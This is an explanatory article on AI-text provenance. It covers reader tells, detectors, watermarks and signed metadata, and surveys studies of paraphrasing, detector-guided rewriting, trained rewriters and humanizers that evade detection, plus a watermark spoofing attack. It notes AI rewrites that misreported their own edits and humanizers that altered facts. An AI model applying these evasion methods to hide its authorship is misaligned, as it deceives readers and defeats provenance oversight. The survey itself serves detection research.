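# Rewriting AI text to hide its origin, and what this does to content provenance

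## How can anyone tell that a text was written by AI?

Content provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was made or changed. Provenance became a pressing issue for text once language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could write fluent prose on request. Four kinds of evidence can link a text to such a model: habits of wording that readers notice, the estimates of detection software, hidden statistical patterns called watermarks, and signed notes attached to files. Each is a signature, meaning any feature, deliberate or not, that makes AI-written text recognisable. Rewriting, often by another AI model, weakens some signatures and erases others. This has also mattered legally since August 2026, when European Union law began requiring AI companies to mark the text their models generate.

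### How a language model writes

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The word "sugary" has almost no chance of coming next. "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely and give the sentence much the same meaning, and the software picks between them at random. Such near-ties are very common in prose but rare in arithmetic.

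Developers train language models in two broad stages. They first train a base model to continue text, most of it written by people. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, which also makes certain words, sentence structures and layouts more likely. The effect on any one sentence may be slight, but it recurs across millions of answers, and people who read enough of them begin to recognise it.

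### Tells and detectors

A tell is a habit of wording or structure that readers associate with AI writing. Anthropic mentions the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly". Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing lists many more, with examples from real articles, to help volunteer editors find undisclosed AI text. Anyone can look for tells without software or permission. But tells are weak evidence, because the models learned their phrasing from human writers. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) repeats the guide's warning that human-written text can also show these signs, and The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* repeats the guide's advice to look for several signs together.

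Most people are bad at telling AI text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, summarizes earlier experiments. In six of them, with 4,600 participants, readers distinguished self-descriptions written by people from those written by AI with 50 to 52% accuracy. In separate work, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

Practice with the models seems to matter more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge whether articles were written by AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and half were AI-written under the same titles. Four readers who never used language models for writing correctly flagged 57% of the AI articles (the true positive rate) but wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones (the false positive rate), and they were confident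 in their judgments. The five who regularly wrote with these models flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones, and their majority vote was wrong on one article out of 300. They relied on overused words, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely hopeful endings.

The panel had only five people, and the models date from 2024. A single new model can also make a reader's knowledge of the signs of AI writing out of date. One of the five caught nearly every AI article in the early rounds, but only 17% of those from o1-pro, an OpenAI model that was new at the time.

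A detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether AI wrote it. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine text. Others calculate how predictable the text is to a language model. Anyone can run a detector without help from the company whose model may have produced the text, but the result only measures how closely the text resembles typical AI prose. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, gave models a one-sentence opening to continue and submitted the continuations to two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. When a person had written the opening, the detectors put the probability of human authorship at 97% and 99% for text from the base version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, but at 30% and 17% for text from the post-trained version. The detectors had mostly learned to recognise the effects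 of post-training.

Detectors return a score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to flag a text as AI-written. Suppose a detector gives five AI texts the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five human texts 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 flags four of the five AI texts and one of the five human texts, which is a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but the detector then flags only three AI texts, which lowers the true positive rate to 60%.

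Researchers often want a single figure that does not depend on the threshold, usually AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten texts above make 25 pairs of one AI text and one human text. The AI text scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88.

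That figure can overstate how well a detector works in practice. A school or a newspaper has to choose one threshold, usually a strict one, and the same detector may catch very little AI text at that threshold. In the comparison by Russell and colleagues, an open detector called Binoculars caught 73% of the o1-pro articles at its ordinary setting but 10% at the setting meant to keep false positives low.

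### Watermarks and signed metadata

Providers can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices. When two words fit equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", the model would ordinarily pick one at random. With a watermark, the pick depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. The text contains no hidden characters and reads as it otherwise would. Someone who holds the key can later recompute the picks and check whether the words match them more often than they would by chance. Anthropic compares this to a board game played with the digits of pi instead of dice. Nobody at the table notices a difference, but someone who knows pi can check the record of moves afterwards.

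Only the provider and those it approves can run the check. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company gives access to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and similar bodies, and to some business customers. OpenAI invites applications from academic and research institutions and decides case by case, according to one of its help pages. A member of the public who receives a suspicious letter can use neither company's check. Each key works only on its own provider's text, so a negative result from Anthropic's test doesn't rule out that another company's model wrote the letter.

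Detection depends heavily on length, because each token adds only a little evidence. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method on which Claude's watermark is based, with two open models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected the watermark in 39% of 200-token passages (about 150 words) and 56 to 59% of 400-token passages. On computer code, which leaves a model few choices of token, the AUROCs were 0.55 and 0.57, barely better than guessing (0.5).

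OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, has better published detection rates. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports detection of about 80% of 200-token texts and 95% of 400-token texts on psychology, at the same false positive rate, with much lower rates for mathematics. The two sets of figures come from different models and texts, so they don't show which method is better. Results for English also don't carry over to every language. In a test of the 24 official EU languages, before any strengthening of the signal, OpenAI detected the watermark in 69% of Spanish samples and 42% of Romanian ones.

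*ByteMark* (2026), a watermarking study, reports AUROC above 0.95 for four watermarks after random deletion or insertion of about 15% of the text. It adds that such a figure does not guarantee a high true positive rate at a threshold chosen on unedited text.

The other kind of mark is a Content Credential, a cryptographically signed note in a file's metadata that records how the file was made or processed. Camera makers and AI companies both use the format, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Anyone can read a Credential with a free checking tool. It can carry more detail than a watermark, such as which tool processed the file and when, and an outsider cannot easily forge it. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), an expert study for the European Commission, rates signed metadata as fully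 reliable against forgery but notes that it fits only richer file formats and is easy to remove.

People often remove a file's signed note by accident. A PDF can store the note alongside the words, but plain text is only a sequence of characters and has no place for it. When someone copies a paragraph from a PDF into an email, the computer copies the characters without the note. Taking a screenshot or changing the file format can also remove it. A watermark stays with the copied paragraph because it consists only of the choice of words.

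### Self-editing, and three acts that look alike

In self-editing, a model rewrites its own or another model's text so that it no longer reads as machine-written. Discussions of self-editing often confuse three acts with different aims. Improving prose makes a text clearer or more accurate. Removing tells changes the reader's impression of who or what wrote it. Removing a deliberate mark, such as a watermark or a file's metadata, defeats a signal that the provider put there. Readers can't see these marks, so removing them doesn't by itself improve the writing.

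Suppose a town's press officer asks a chatbot for a 400-word release about the local library. The chatbot supplies a PDF with a Content Credential, the text carries a watermark, and it opens like this:

> The Harrow Street library is not just a building; it is a testament to the spirit of its community. Every day it quietly welcomes over 300 visitors, offering books, computers and a vibrant space for learning. As the town evolves, the library will continue to play a crucial role in its future.

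When the officer pastes the text into the town's website, the Credential is lost, though she didn't mean to hide anything. The words are unchanged, so the tells and the watermark remain, and a detector has the same text to analyze.

She then looks up the attendance figures, changes 300 to 240, adds the opening hours and cuts the hopeful last sentence, which contained nothing useful to residents. These edits improve the prose, and they also happen to remove a few watermarked words and a sign of AI writing, the hopeful ending.

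Next she takes out "testament", "quietly" and "vibrant". She may find the words empty, or she may not want residents to guess that she used a chatbot. The edited page is the same either way, so nobody can reliably infer her aim from it. A reader looking for signs of AI writing now has little evidence. A detector may still flag the release, because it can respond to many other features. The watermark may also still be detectable across the full 400 words if she has edited the rest as lightly. In the OpenAI results that Rijo reports, though, changing a quarter of the words was enough to hide most watermarks.

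If she instead has a model rewrite the whole release to sound like a person wrote it, that is self-editing in the strict sense. The rewrite replaces nearly every word and removes most of the original watermark. But the rewriting model may add its own watermark. Anthropic explains that its mark attaches to whatever words Claude chooses, so a rewrite by Claude would add a new one. A text can therefore lose all visible signs of AI writing and still carry a watermark. The officer would be removing a deliberate mark, in the sense above, only if she set out to strip the Credential from the PDF or had the text reworded to defeat the watermark test.

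### Involvement, authorship and truth

The library release also shows why it helps to separate three questions: whether AI was involved, who the author is, and whether the text is true. The four signals provide uneven evidence about the first. A detected mark is good evidence that a particular company's model handled the text, but a missing mark is weak evidence because the passage may be too short, heavily edited, or from a model that adds no mark.

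Authorship is harder to establish, because a watermark reflects only who chose the words, and people usually mean more than that by an author. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of communications staff who draft a press release themselves, use Claude only to tidy or translate it, and could end up with an AI mark on their own work. According to Anthropic, correcting the commas in a human draft leaves too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected, but a translation carries the mark throughout, even when every idea in it came from a person. The test cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed writing.

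These signals don't show whether a text is true. The release gave the wrong number of visitors until the officer corrected it, and the error did not weaken its watermark. A watermark can even make a false claim appear to come from the wrong source. Puccetti describes a spoofing attack, in which someone changes a few words of a watermarked text so that it makes a harmful claim. Most of the model's word choices remain, so the test still comes back positive, and the provider appears responsible for a statement its model never produced.

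## Does paraphrasing defeat AI-text detectors?

Paraphrasing rewords a text while keeping its meaning, which changes all the evidence a detector has. The effect depends on what the detector measures and how the rewriter chooses words. One pass through an ordinary paraphrasing model now often leaves a text detectable, and sometimes makes it look more machine-written. Rewriters that use a detector's scores to choose words have brought detection close to zero in most published tests, though some of these rewriters badly damage the meaning.

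### What the detectors measure

Detectors that calculate predictability are called likelihood-based, and their simplest measure is perplexity. A language model, usually a small open one, reads the text from the start and computes, for each token, the probability it would have given that token at that point. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

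Suppose a model assigns the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If a rewriter replaces the last token with a rarer synonym of probability 1/64, the product falls to 1/512 and the perplexity doubles to 8.

Chat models tend to produce likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used GPT-2, a small early language model, to measure the perplexity of answers that people and ChatGPT had given to the same questions. The median was 44 for the human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's.

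Perplexity alone is a crude test, because some subjects are more predictable than others whoever writes about them. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, the two likelihood-based detectors that researchers test most often, both correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT compares each token's log probability with the average for all the tokens the model could have produced at that point. Suppose the next word could be "grey" with probability 1/2, "overcast" with 1/4 or "leaden" with 1/4. The base-2 logarithms are −1, −2 and −2, and their average, weighted by probability, is −1.5. "Grey" is therefore 0.5 above the average and "leaden" 0.5 below it. The detector adds up these differences over the whole text and divides the sum by its standard deviation. A high score means that the text's words are, on the whole, likelier than words drawn at random from the model would be.

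Binoculars uses two closely related models. It takes the logarithm of the text's perplexity under one model and divides it by a measure of how improbable the other model's predictions are under the first at the same points in the text. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text. With either detector, replacing a word with a rarer one generally moves the score towards "human", and replacing it with a more common one moves it towards "AI". A paraphrase makes many replacements of both kinds, so the net effect depends on which words the rewriter tends to choose.

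Trained classifiers learn from examples instead of using a predefined formula. Developers take an existing language model, often RoBERTa, and adjust its weights until it outputs a number near 1 for AI text and near 0 for human text. They don't specify which features of vocabulary or sentence structure it should use. Rewording lowers the output only if it removes features the classifier happened to learn as signs of AI text, or adds ones it associates with human writing.

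Replacing words with synonyms affects the two families of detectors differently. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested documents in which about a fifth of the words had been replaced with synonyms. At thresholds that flagged 1% of unedited human documents, Binoculars caught 74% of the AI originals but 30% of the altered versions, and Fast-DetectGPT fell from 69% to 22%. AI text consists largely of high-probability words, so most replacements were less likely than the original words. Two trained classifiers barely changed in AUROC, but their robustness was of limited use because they caught only 24% and 23% of the originals, and 16% and 17% of the altered versions.

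### Plain paraphrasing

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, the first widely used paraphrasing attack. DIPPER is a model that rewrites whole paragraphs and lets the user control how much changes. Its paraphrases kept the original meaning and easily evaded the detectors of the time. Other researchers then adopted DIPPER as a standard stress test, and some developers began to train detectors against paraphrasers.

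DIPPER is much less effective against current detectors. Shill and Nandi ran nine detectors on AI texts from 11 language models after a single DIPPER pass. AUROC rose for five of the detectors, but all nine caught fewer AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94, while the share of AI texts it caught fell from 74% to 68%. Some older methods lost far more. For example, the share caught by a detector based on average token probability fell from 21% to 6%.

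A small example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose five human texts score 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.85, so the detector flags none of them. Five AI texts score 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.15. The detector catches three of them, and its AUROC is 18/25, or 0.72. After paraphrasing, the AI texts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The two that the detector missed now score above most of the human texts, which raises the AUROC to 21/25, or 0.84, but the detector now catches only one of the five. DIPPER similarly made the real scores more uniform.

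AUROC also rose because researchers usually paraphrase only the AI texts and compare them with untouched human ones, so a detector can score higher by recognising the paraphraser. To check for this, Shill and Nandi also scored human documents paraphrased by DIPPER, and found that it had left its own signature on them too. At thresholds that flagged 1% of the human originals, Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased versions and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. When both the human and AI texts were paraphrased, the AUROC of Binoculars was 0.81, lower than its 0.85 on unedited text.

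Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, report perplexities that help to explain this. Their AI texts came from MAGE, a public collection that includes output from older models. These texts had an average perplexity of 14.9, compared with 15.0 for the human texts. When a Llama 3 chat model paraphrased the AI texts, the average fell to 9.3, because the newer model replaced the older models' wording with its own, which was more predictable. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.87, but at a 1% false positive rate it detected about a third of the AI texts both before and after paraphrasing.

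Baidya and colleagues found much the same with trained classifiers. They took 200 AI answers from each of two question-and-answer collections, had a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite them in a more casual style, and scored the results with five classifiers. This light rewriting raised AUROC in nine of the ten combinations of classifier and collection and lowered it in the other, from 0.990 to 0.951, although they say in their summary that it never lowered AUROC. They suggest that the small model added recognisable patterns of its own to ChatGPT's.

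A second, heavier round of rewriting did reduce detection. On the ChatGPT answers, the detection rate fell from 100% to 91% for the most resistant classifier and from 99.5% to 67.5% for the least resistant. These rates probably overstate how well the detectors work, because Baidya and colleagues flagged any text with a score above 0.5 instead of fixing the false positive rate, and some classifiers gave human writing high scores too. On the second collection, one classifier flagged every original AI text but also gave the human texts an average AI probability of 0.85. Heavy rewriting might have hidden considerably more AI texts at a threshold strict enough to protect human writers from false positives.

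Paraphrasing every document before scoring it made detection worse in a test by Shill and Nandi. This might in principle have helped if paraphrasing can make AI text look more machine-like, because an attacker can polish a text until it passes but can't control what someone else's paraphraser will do to it. The test used 100 human and 100 AI documents, with five paraphrases of each. Paraphrasing lowered the average Fast-DetectGPT score from 4.56 to −0.50 for AI documents and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human ones, shrinking the gap from 4.80 to 1.18. AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and from 0.96 to 0.77 on AI documents that an attacker had already paraphrased. The paraphraser had overwritten much of the wording that distinguished the two groups.

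### Human drafts that a model rewrites

Many people write a draft themselves and ask a chatbot to improve it. Detectors perform far worse on such text than their usual test results suggest. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a benchmark to measure the difference. They started with 1,800 human texts, drawn from news, short stories and web pages, and used four open language models. Each model wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote the human text, and rewrote its own text. At a 1% false positive rate, the two best detectors caught the following shares:

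| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 91% | 94% |
| Written by a model, then rewritten by the same model | 78% | 83% |
| Written by a person, then rewritten by a model | 31% | 15% |

Running AI text through the same model again changes little, presumably because the text is already phrased the way the model would phrase it. When a model rewrites a human draft, it keeps the author's facts and the relationships between them. A model might not have predicted these, so they may keep the text's statistics closer to human writing. Perrone and Romano do not attribute the whole difference to the human origin, because the models also changed the human drafts much more. On a scale from 0 (no change in wording) to 1 (complete replacement), the human drafts changed by 0.60 and the AI texts by 0.35. Separating the two causes would require an experiment that rewrites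 both equally heavily.

These results fit well with Shill and Nandi's. Both pairs of researchers found that Binoculars flags about 15% of human texts that a model has rewritten, compared with 1% of unrewritten human texts. Whether 15% is too low or too high depends on the rule the detector is meant to enforce. A publisher that bans any use of AI would miss most of the rewritten articles. A teacher who allows AI for polishing but not for drafting would wrongly suspect about one in seven of the students who used it only for polishing.

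Newer models may be even harder for likelihood-based detectors. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) told AI models to restyle passages from American federal agencies in a stereotypically AI manner. On 38 passages restyled by two 2026 models, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate the AI version as more human than the human original. The sample is small, and official prose is formulaic, which may have made the originals look unusually machine-like. A person looking for signs of AI writing would probably have noticed some, though, because the instructions asked for connectives such as "Furthermore" and strings of abstract nouns.

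### Paraphrasing with a detector's feedback

An ordinary paraphraser has no information about which of its changes affect a detector's score. Cheng and colleagues built a system that uses those scores to guide a chat model as it rewords the text one token at a time. At each step, the model proposes several likely next tokens, a detector scores the text so far with each of them added, and the system keeps the token that makes the text score as most human-like. This requires no extra training, only access to a detector, which can be different from the one that later evaluates the text.

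One test of guided paraphrasing, in which a detector steers the rewriting, used 2,000 AI texts. It covered four trained classifiers, two likelihood-based detectors and two watermark tests, all at a 1% false positive rate. When an old RoBERTa classifier from OpenAI guided the paraphrasing, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 32% to 0.3%, and that of RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphraser, fell from 12% to 4%. These two detectors had caught few of the original texts, so the most informative result is for the classifier released with the MAGE collection. It caught 77% of the originals, 62% after plain paraphrasing and 14% after guided paraphrasing. When the MAGE classifier itself guided the paraphrasing, it caught less than 5%.

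Surprisingly, paraphrasing guided by one detector also works against others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all converge on a similar model of human writing, because they must all avoid flagging text written by people. A paraphrase that gets past one detector therefore tends to get past the rest. The perplexity scores are consistent with this explanation, since guided paraphrases averaged between 14.3 and 17.1, close to the 15.0 for human text, whereas plain paraphrases averaged 9.3. In a quality comparison without human raters, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the guided paraphrases slightly lower than the plain ones, at about 4.5 against 4.75 out of 5.

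### Rewriters trained against detectors

Guided paraphrasing uses a detector at every step, but an attacker can instead use one only during training. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained a small open model to paraphrase AI texts through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward was higher when two detectors rated the paraphrase as human and when a similarity measure indicated that it kept the original topic and meaning. After training, the model rewrote each test text once, without using a detector.

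Ranganath and Ramesh used Fast-DetectGPT and a RoBERTa classifier to train their rewriter, and set aside Binoculars and the MAGE classifier for testing. At a 1% false positive rate, the four detectors caught an average of 45% of the original AI texts, 28% after plain paraphrasing, and 2.4% after the trained rewriter had rewritten them. The following table compares some of these results with those of Cheng and colleagues, all given as the share of AI texts caught at a 1% false positive rate.

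| Detector | Tested by | Original | Plain paraphrase | Guided or trained rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE classifier | Cheng and colleagues | 77% | 62% | 14% |
| MAGE classifier | Ranganath and Ramesh | 84% | 72% | 9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Cheng and colleagues | 32% | 33% | 0.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Ranganath and Ramesh | 39% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | Ranganath and Ramesh | 37% | 16% | 0.2% |

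Plain paraphrasing had almost no effect on Fast-DetectGPT in one of the two sets of tests, but cut its detection rate by more than half in the other. The two teams used different paraphrasing models and instructions, so no single figure describes the effect of paraphrasing. Attacks aimed at evading detection gave much more consistent results.

StealthRL's success, however, came with large losses in meaning and quality. Ranganath and Ramesh used a language model to estimate how strongly the original and the rewrite implied each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, plain paraphrases averaged 0.97 and StealthRL's rewrites averaged 0.32. An AI judge rated the quality of StealthRL's rewrites at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for plain paraphrases. Many of the rewrites would not suit someone who needed to keep the original content.

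Binoculars also rated nearly every rewritten AI text as more human than nearly every text by a person, giving it an AUROC of only 0.055. The rewrites had an average perplexity of 149 under GPT-2, against 27 for the original AI texts. A defender who expected this particular attack could reverse the Binoculars score to flag text that looks implausibly human, which would raise the AUROC on these rewrites to 0.945, but Ranganath and Ramesh did not test any defences.

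In *MASH*, Gu, Li and Hu (2026) trained a rewriter on human writing as well as detector scores. Nobody has a large supply of AI texts paired with human versions of the same content, so they collected human texts, had a language model paraphrase them into AI style, and trained a small model to turn each paraphrase back into the original. They then collected the small model's outputs that a detector still flagged and trained it to prefer the human originals to those outputs. A final step polishes awkward sentences and keeps a change only if the detector still rates the text as human.

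Gu and colleagues tested MASH on six kinds of writing with five detectors: two trained classifiers, Binoculars, and the commercial services Writer and Scribbr. On average, 92% of the rewritten texts passed as human. Against the main RoBERTa classifier, the rate ranged from 73% for Reuters news to 100% for science and engineering. DIPPER's rate against the same classifier was between 0% and 57%. This comparison uses a score threshold of 0.5, not a fixed false positive rate. Gu and colleagues also plotted detection curves for three of the six kinds of writing. At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell to near zero for at least two of them, social science and science and engineering.

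The commercial results matter because most other experiments use open research detectors. MASH evaded Writer and Scribbr 89% of the time on average, but only 66% and 59% of the time on Reuters news. MASH did best on science and engineering texts, nearly all of which passed both services, but this result deserves some suspicion because those rewrites were the least similar to their originals.

### What separates the attacks that work

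Repeated plain paraphrasing is not enough to evade detection. When Cheng and colleagues had a model reword its own paraphrase, the MAGE classifier still caught 59% of the AI texts after three rounds, compared with 62% after one, and the quality rating fell from 4.75 to 4.26. A single guided pass reduced detection to 14% with a rating of 4.48. Successful attacks select words for their effect on a detector or their resemblance to human writing, whereas plain paraphrasing mostly replaces one model's patterns with another's.

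An attack's success also depends on which detector the rewriter is trained against. In the MASH experiments, a rewriter trained against classifiers also fooled Binoculars, but one trained against Binoculars did not fool the classifiers. Gu and colleagues infer that learning to fool a classifier also corrects the word statistics that likelihood-based detectors rely on. When they trained MASH against a detector for one kind of writing and tested it on another, it usually still worked, but its success dropped to almost nothing in the cases that involved Reuters news. An attacker who misjudges what the real detector learned may therefore fail completely. The defender can also adapt, for example by training on the rewriter's output.

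Detection sometimes depends more on which model wrote the original text than on the attack. Shill and Nandi found that Binoculars separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but scored only 0.43 on text from MPT, an older open model. No attack they tested lowered the detector's overall AUROC by nearly as much. Text from some models, including the base models that Xu and colleagues tested, looks human to detectors before anyone rewrites it. An experiment that starts from such text can make a weak paraphraser seem effective, or even seem to help the detector.

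Commercial humanizers, which rewrite AI text so that it passes as human, vary just as widely in effectiveness. Wang and colleagues examined the output of 11 of them. Seven commercial detectors gave the rewritten texts an average probability of being human that ranged from 0.13 for the least effective tool to 0.96 for the most effective. An open humanizer that they ran themselves made AI-styled federal texts slightly easier for Binoculars to recognise, raising the detector's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.65.

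A tool can evade detectors without keeping the text accurate. Each of the 11 commercial tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted passage in 35 to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted passages were sample phrases rather than anyone's actual words, but even when only numbers and names are counted, ten of the tools changed or dropped at least one in at least a fifth of the documents. The tools that evaded detectors best tended to preserve somewhat fewer of these details, but with so few tools the pattern could be chance. Two of the tools that were worst at evading detectors still changed or dropped details in about half of the documents.

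## Can a model remove its own stylistic habits?

A chatbot asked to sound less like a chatbot must use the same weights that gave it its habits. How far it can succeed depends on where those habits come from. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing attributes them to both stages of training. A model first learns to predict likely text, so it tends to replace unusual facts with statements that would fit many subjects. For example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". Post-training then favours prose that pleases as many people as possible. Formatting habits may have the same source. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of votes on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, that found a strong preference for headings, lists and bold text.

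In the continuation test by Xu and colleagues, GPTZero and Pangram rated the base Llama model's text as far more human than the post-trained version's. This suggests that the pull towards likely text isn't the main cause of these stylistic habits, since base models learn only to predict text and would otherwise show the habits too. The test used 512 openings, half by people and half by AI. The gap was similar for both kinds of opening and for Qwen, another family of open models, though continuations of human openings were rated slightly more human.

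A follow-up experiment is better evidence of cause, because it changes a single model instead of comparing two. Xu and colleagues trained the post-trained models further on ordinary educational web pages, without any reference to detectors or style, and the models regained much of their lost human-likeness. That supports post-training as the main source of the signature, but it doesn't show that base models write like people. A detector trained mainly on chatbot output could miss habits peculiar to base models.

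Providers can't easily use the same retraining, because chatbots need to follow instructions. The retrained models continued text in a human-looking way, but they no longer followed instructions and were useless as paraphrasers. Xu and colleagues don't settle whether post-training must leave traces or better methods could avoid them.

### Rewriting with a base model

Xu and colleagues built a rewriting method on this finding, called Humanization by Iterative Paraphrasing (HIP). Like MASH, it trains a model to turn AI paraphrases of human passages back into the originals, but it starts from a base model, trains it as little as possible and uses no detector at any stage. The trained model then rewrites a text up to ten times, and each round replaces more of the AI wording that would otherwise influence the next round.

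In a test on 256 AI passages, GPTZero and Pangram generally rated text as more likely to be human after more rounds of rewriting, but its score for preserved meaning fell. HIP balanced the two better than any other method tested. StealthRL had cut detection to 2.4% across four open detectors, but neither it nor plain paraphrasing achieved a worthwhile trade-off against these two commercial ones.

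One variation suggests that the signature involves more than a set of overused words. Xu and colleagues trained only the model's last layer, which converts the model's internal state into a probability for each token. This can make suspicious words rarer but change little else. With this restriction, the Llama version's rewrites lost much more meaning for each gain in human-likeness, and the Qwen version scored far below the standard HIP rewriter on both detectors.

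HIP also worked on post-trained Llama and Qwen models, so the rewriter doesn't have to start as a base model. It failed on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model that outsiders can train only through the company's service. The rewrites kept the original meaning, but the detectors soon rated them as clearly AI-written and continued to do so. Xu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service adds its own post-training, but they could not check this.

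The scores for meaning deserve some caution. GPT-5-nano, another small OpenAI model, gave them on a scale from 0 to 10. Xu and colleagues print one example in full, an AI-written news story about police officers who built a sandcastle "crime scene" during a training exercise. Both detectors gave the original a 0% probability of being human-written and the tenth rewrite 100%. GPT-5-nano rated that rewrite 9 out of 10 for meaning, but it had moved an earlier police scandal from 2016 to November 2018 and quoted Dorset Police as "appalled", a word that is not in the original.

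### Lists of tells as instructions

Few people train their own rewriter. It is much easier to give a chatbot a list of the signs of AI writing and ask it to avoid them, which is the simplest form of style-targeted rewriting. Wikipedia's volunteers had already compiled such a list to detect AI text. Their AI clean-up group has tracked machine-written text on the site since late 2023, according to The Decoder. By August 2025, a writer in Fast Company (2025) was suggesting the whole list as instructions for a chatbot, and found the resulting prose noticeably better. Chen, in *Humanizer*, packaged the list as a "skill", a file of instructions that an AI agent loads when a task calls for it. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the project to 18 January 2026. The company Nous Research has since made it a default part of its Hermes agent.

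The guide asks editors not to treat the signs as the problem to fix, because "that could just make detection harder". On Wikipedia, an inflated phrase or broken formatting is a reason to check an article for more serious faults. If someone removes only these signs, editors lose that reason to look for the faults that remain.

Models sometimes fail even at the tidying. The guide describes rewrites that introduced a promotional tone but were described in their edit summaries as removing one. Plain paraphrasing can have a similar effect. In experiments by Russell and colleagues, expert readers who correctly identified GPT-4o's articles mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 70% of their explanations, and in 88% after GPT-4o's articles had been paraphrased.

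Russell and colleagues also tested much more careful instructions. They paid their five expert readers to write down the clues they looked for, and combined the answers into a guidebook. They then gave the guidebook to o1-pro and asked for 30 articles that would get past any reader who used the guidebook. The model was given the clues before it wrote, so it was avoiding them rather than rewriting text to remove them, but this tests the same ability.

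By one measure, o1-pro hid its stylistic habits very well. When GPT-4o checked articles against the guidebook, it caught 26 of 30 ordinary o1-pro articles but only one of the 30 humanized ones. Several detectors also did worse on the humanized articles. Binoculars' detection rate, at its ordinary setting, fell from 73% to 7%.

The expert readers were much harder to fool. By majority vote, they identified all 30 humanized articles and wrongly flagged none of the 30 human ones. Four of the five caught between 26 and 30 of the AI articles, although one of the four also flagged seven human articles. The fifth caught none. This reader had already missed most of the ordinary o1-pro articles, after taking contractions and slang as signs of a human author. The other four were less certain than before, and the panel gave its lowest confidence rating in 15% of its judgments.

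The successful readers found clues that the instructions had not removed. They noticed, for example, that the humanized articles gave people titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than journalists do. One reader objected to descriptions of wheat that "stores" a lineage and genes that are "honed". The instructions may even cause such oddities, since a model that has to avoid its usual word may choose one that fits badly.

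The majority vote was perfect, but individual readers differed so much that an editor who relied on one experienced colleague might have picked the one who caught nothing.

### Fine-tuning on human prose

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on chosen texts, changes the model's habits directly. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared it with prompting in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked AI models and graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The prompted models received the same instructions as the human writers, along with examples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works. The table shows how many of the AI texts the two commercial detectors flagged, beside the results of Russell and colleagues.

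| AI texts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| o1-pro articles, ordinary instructions | 100% | 77% |
| o1-pro articles, instructions to avoid tells | 90% | 47% |
| Literary passages, prompted models | 97% | 91% |
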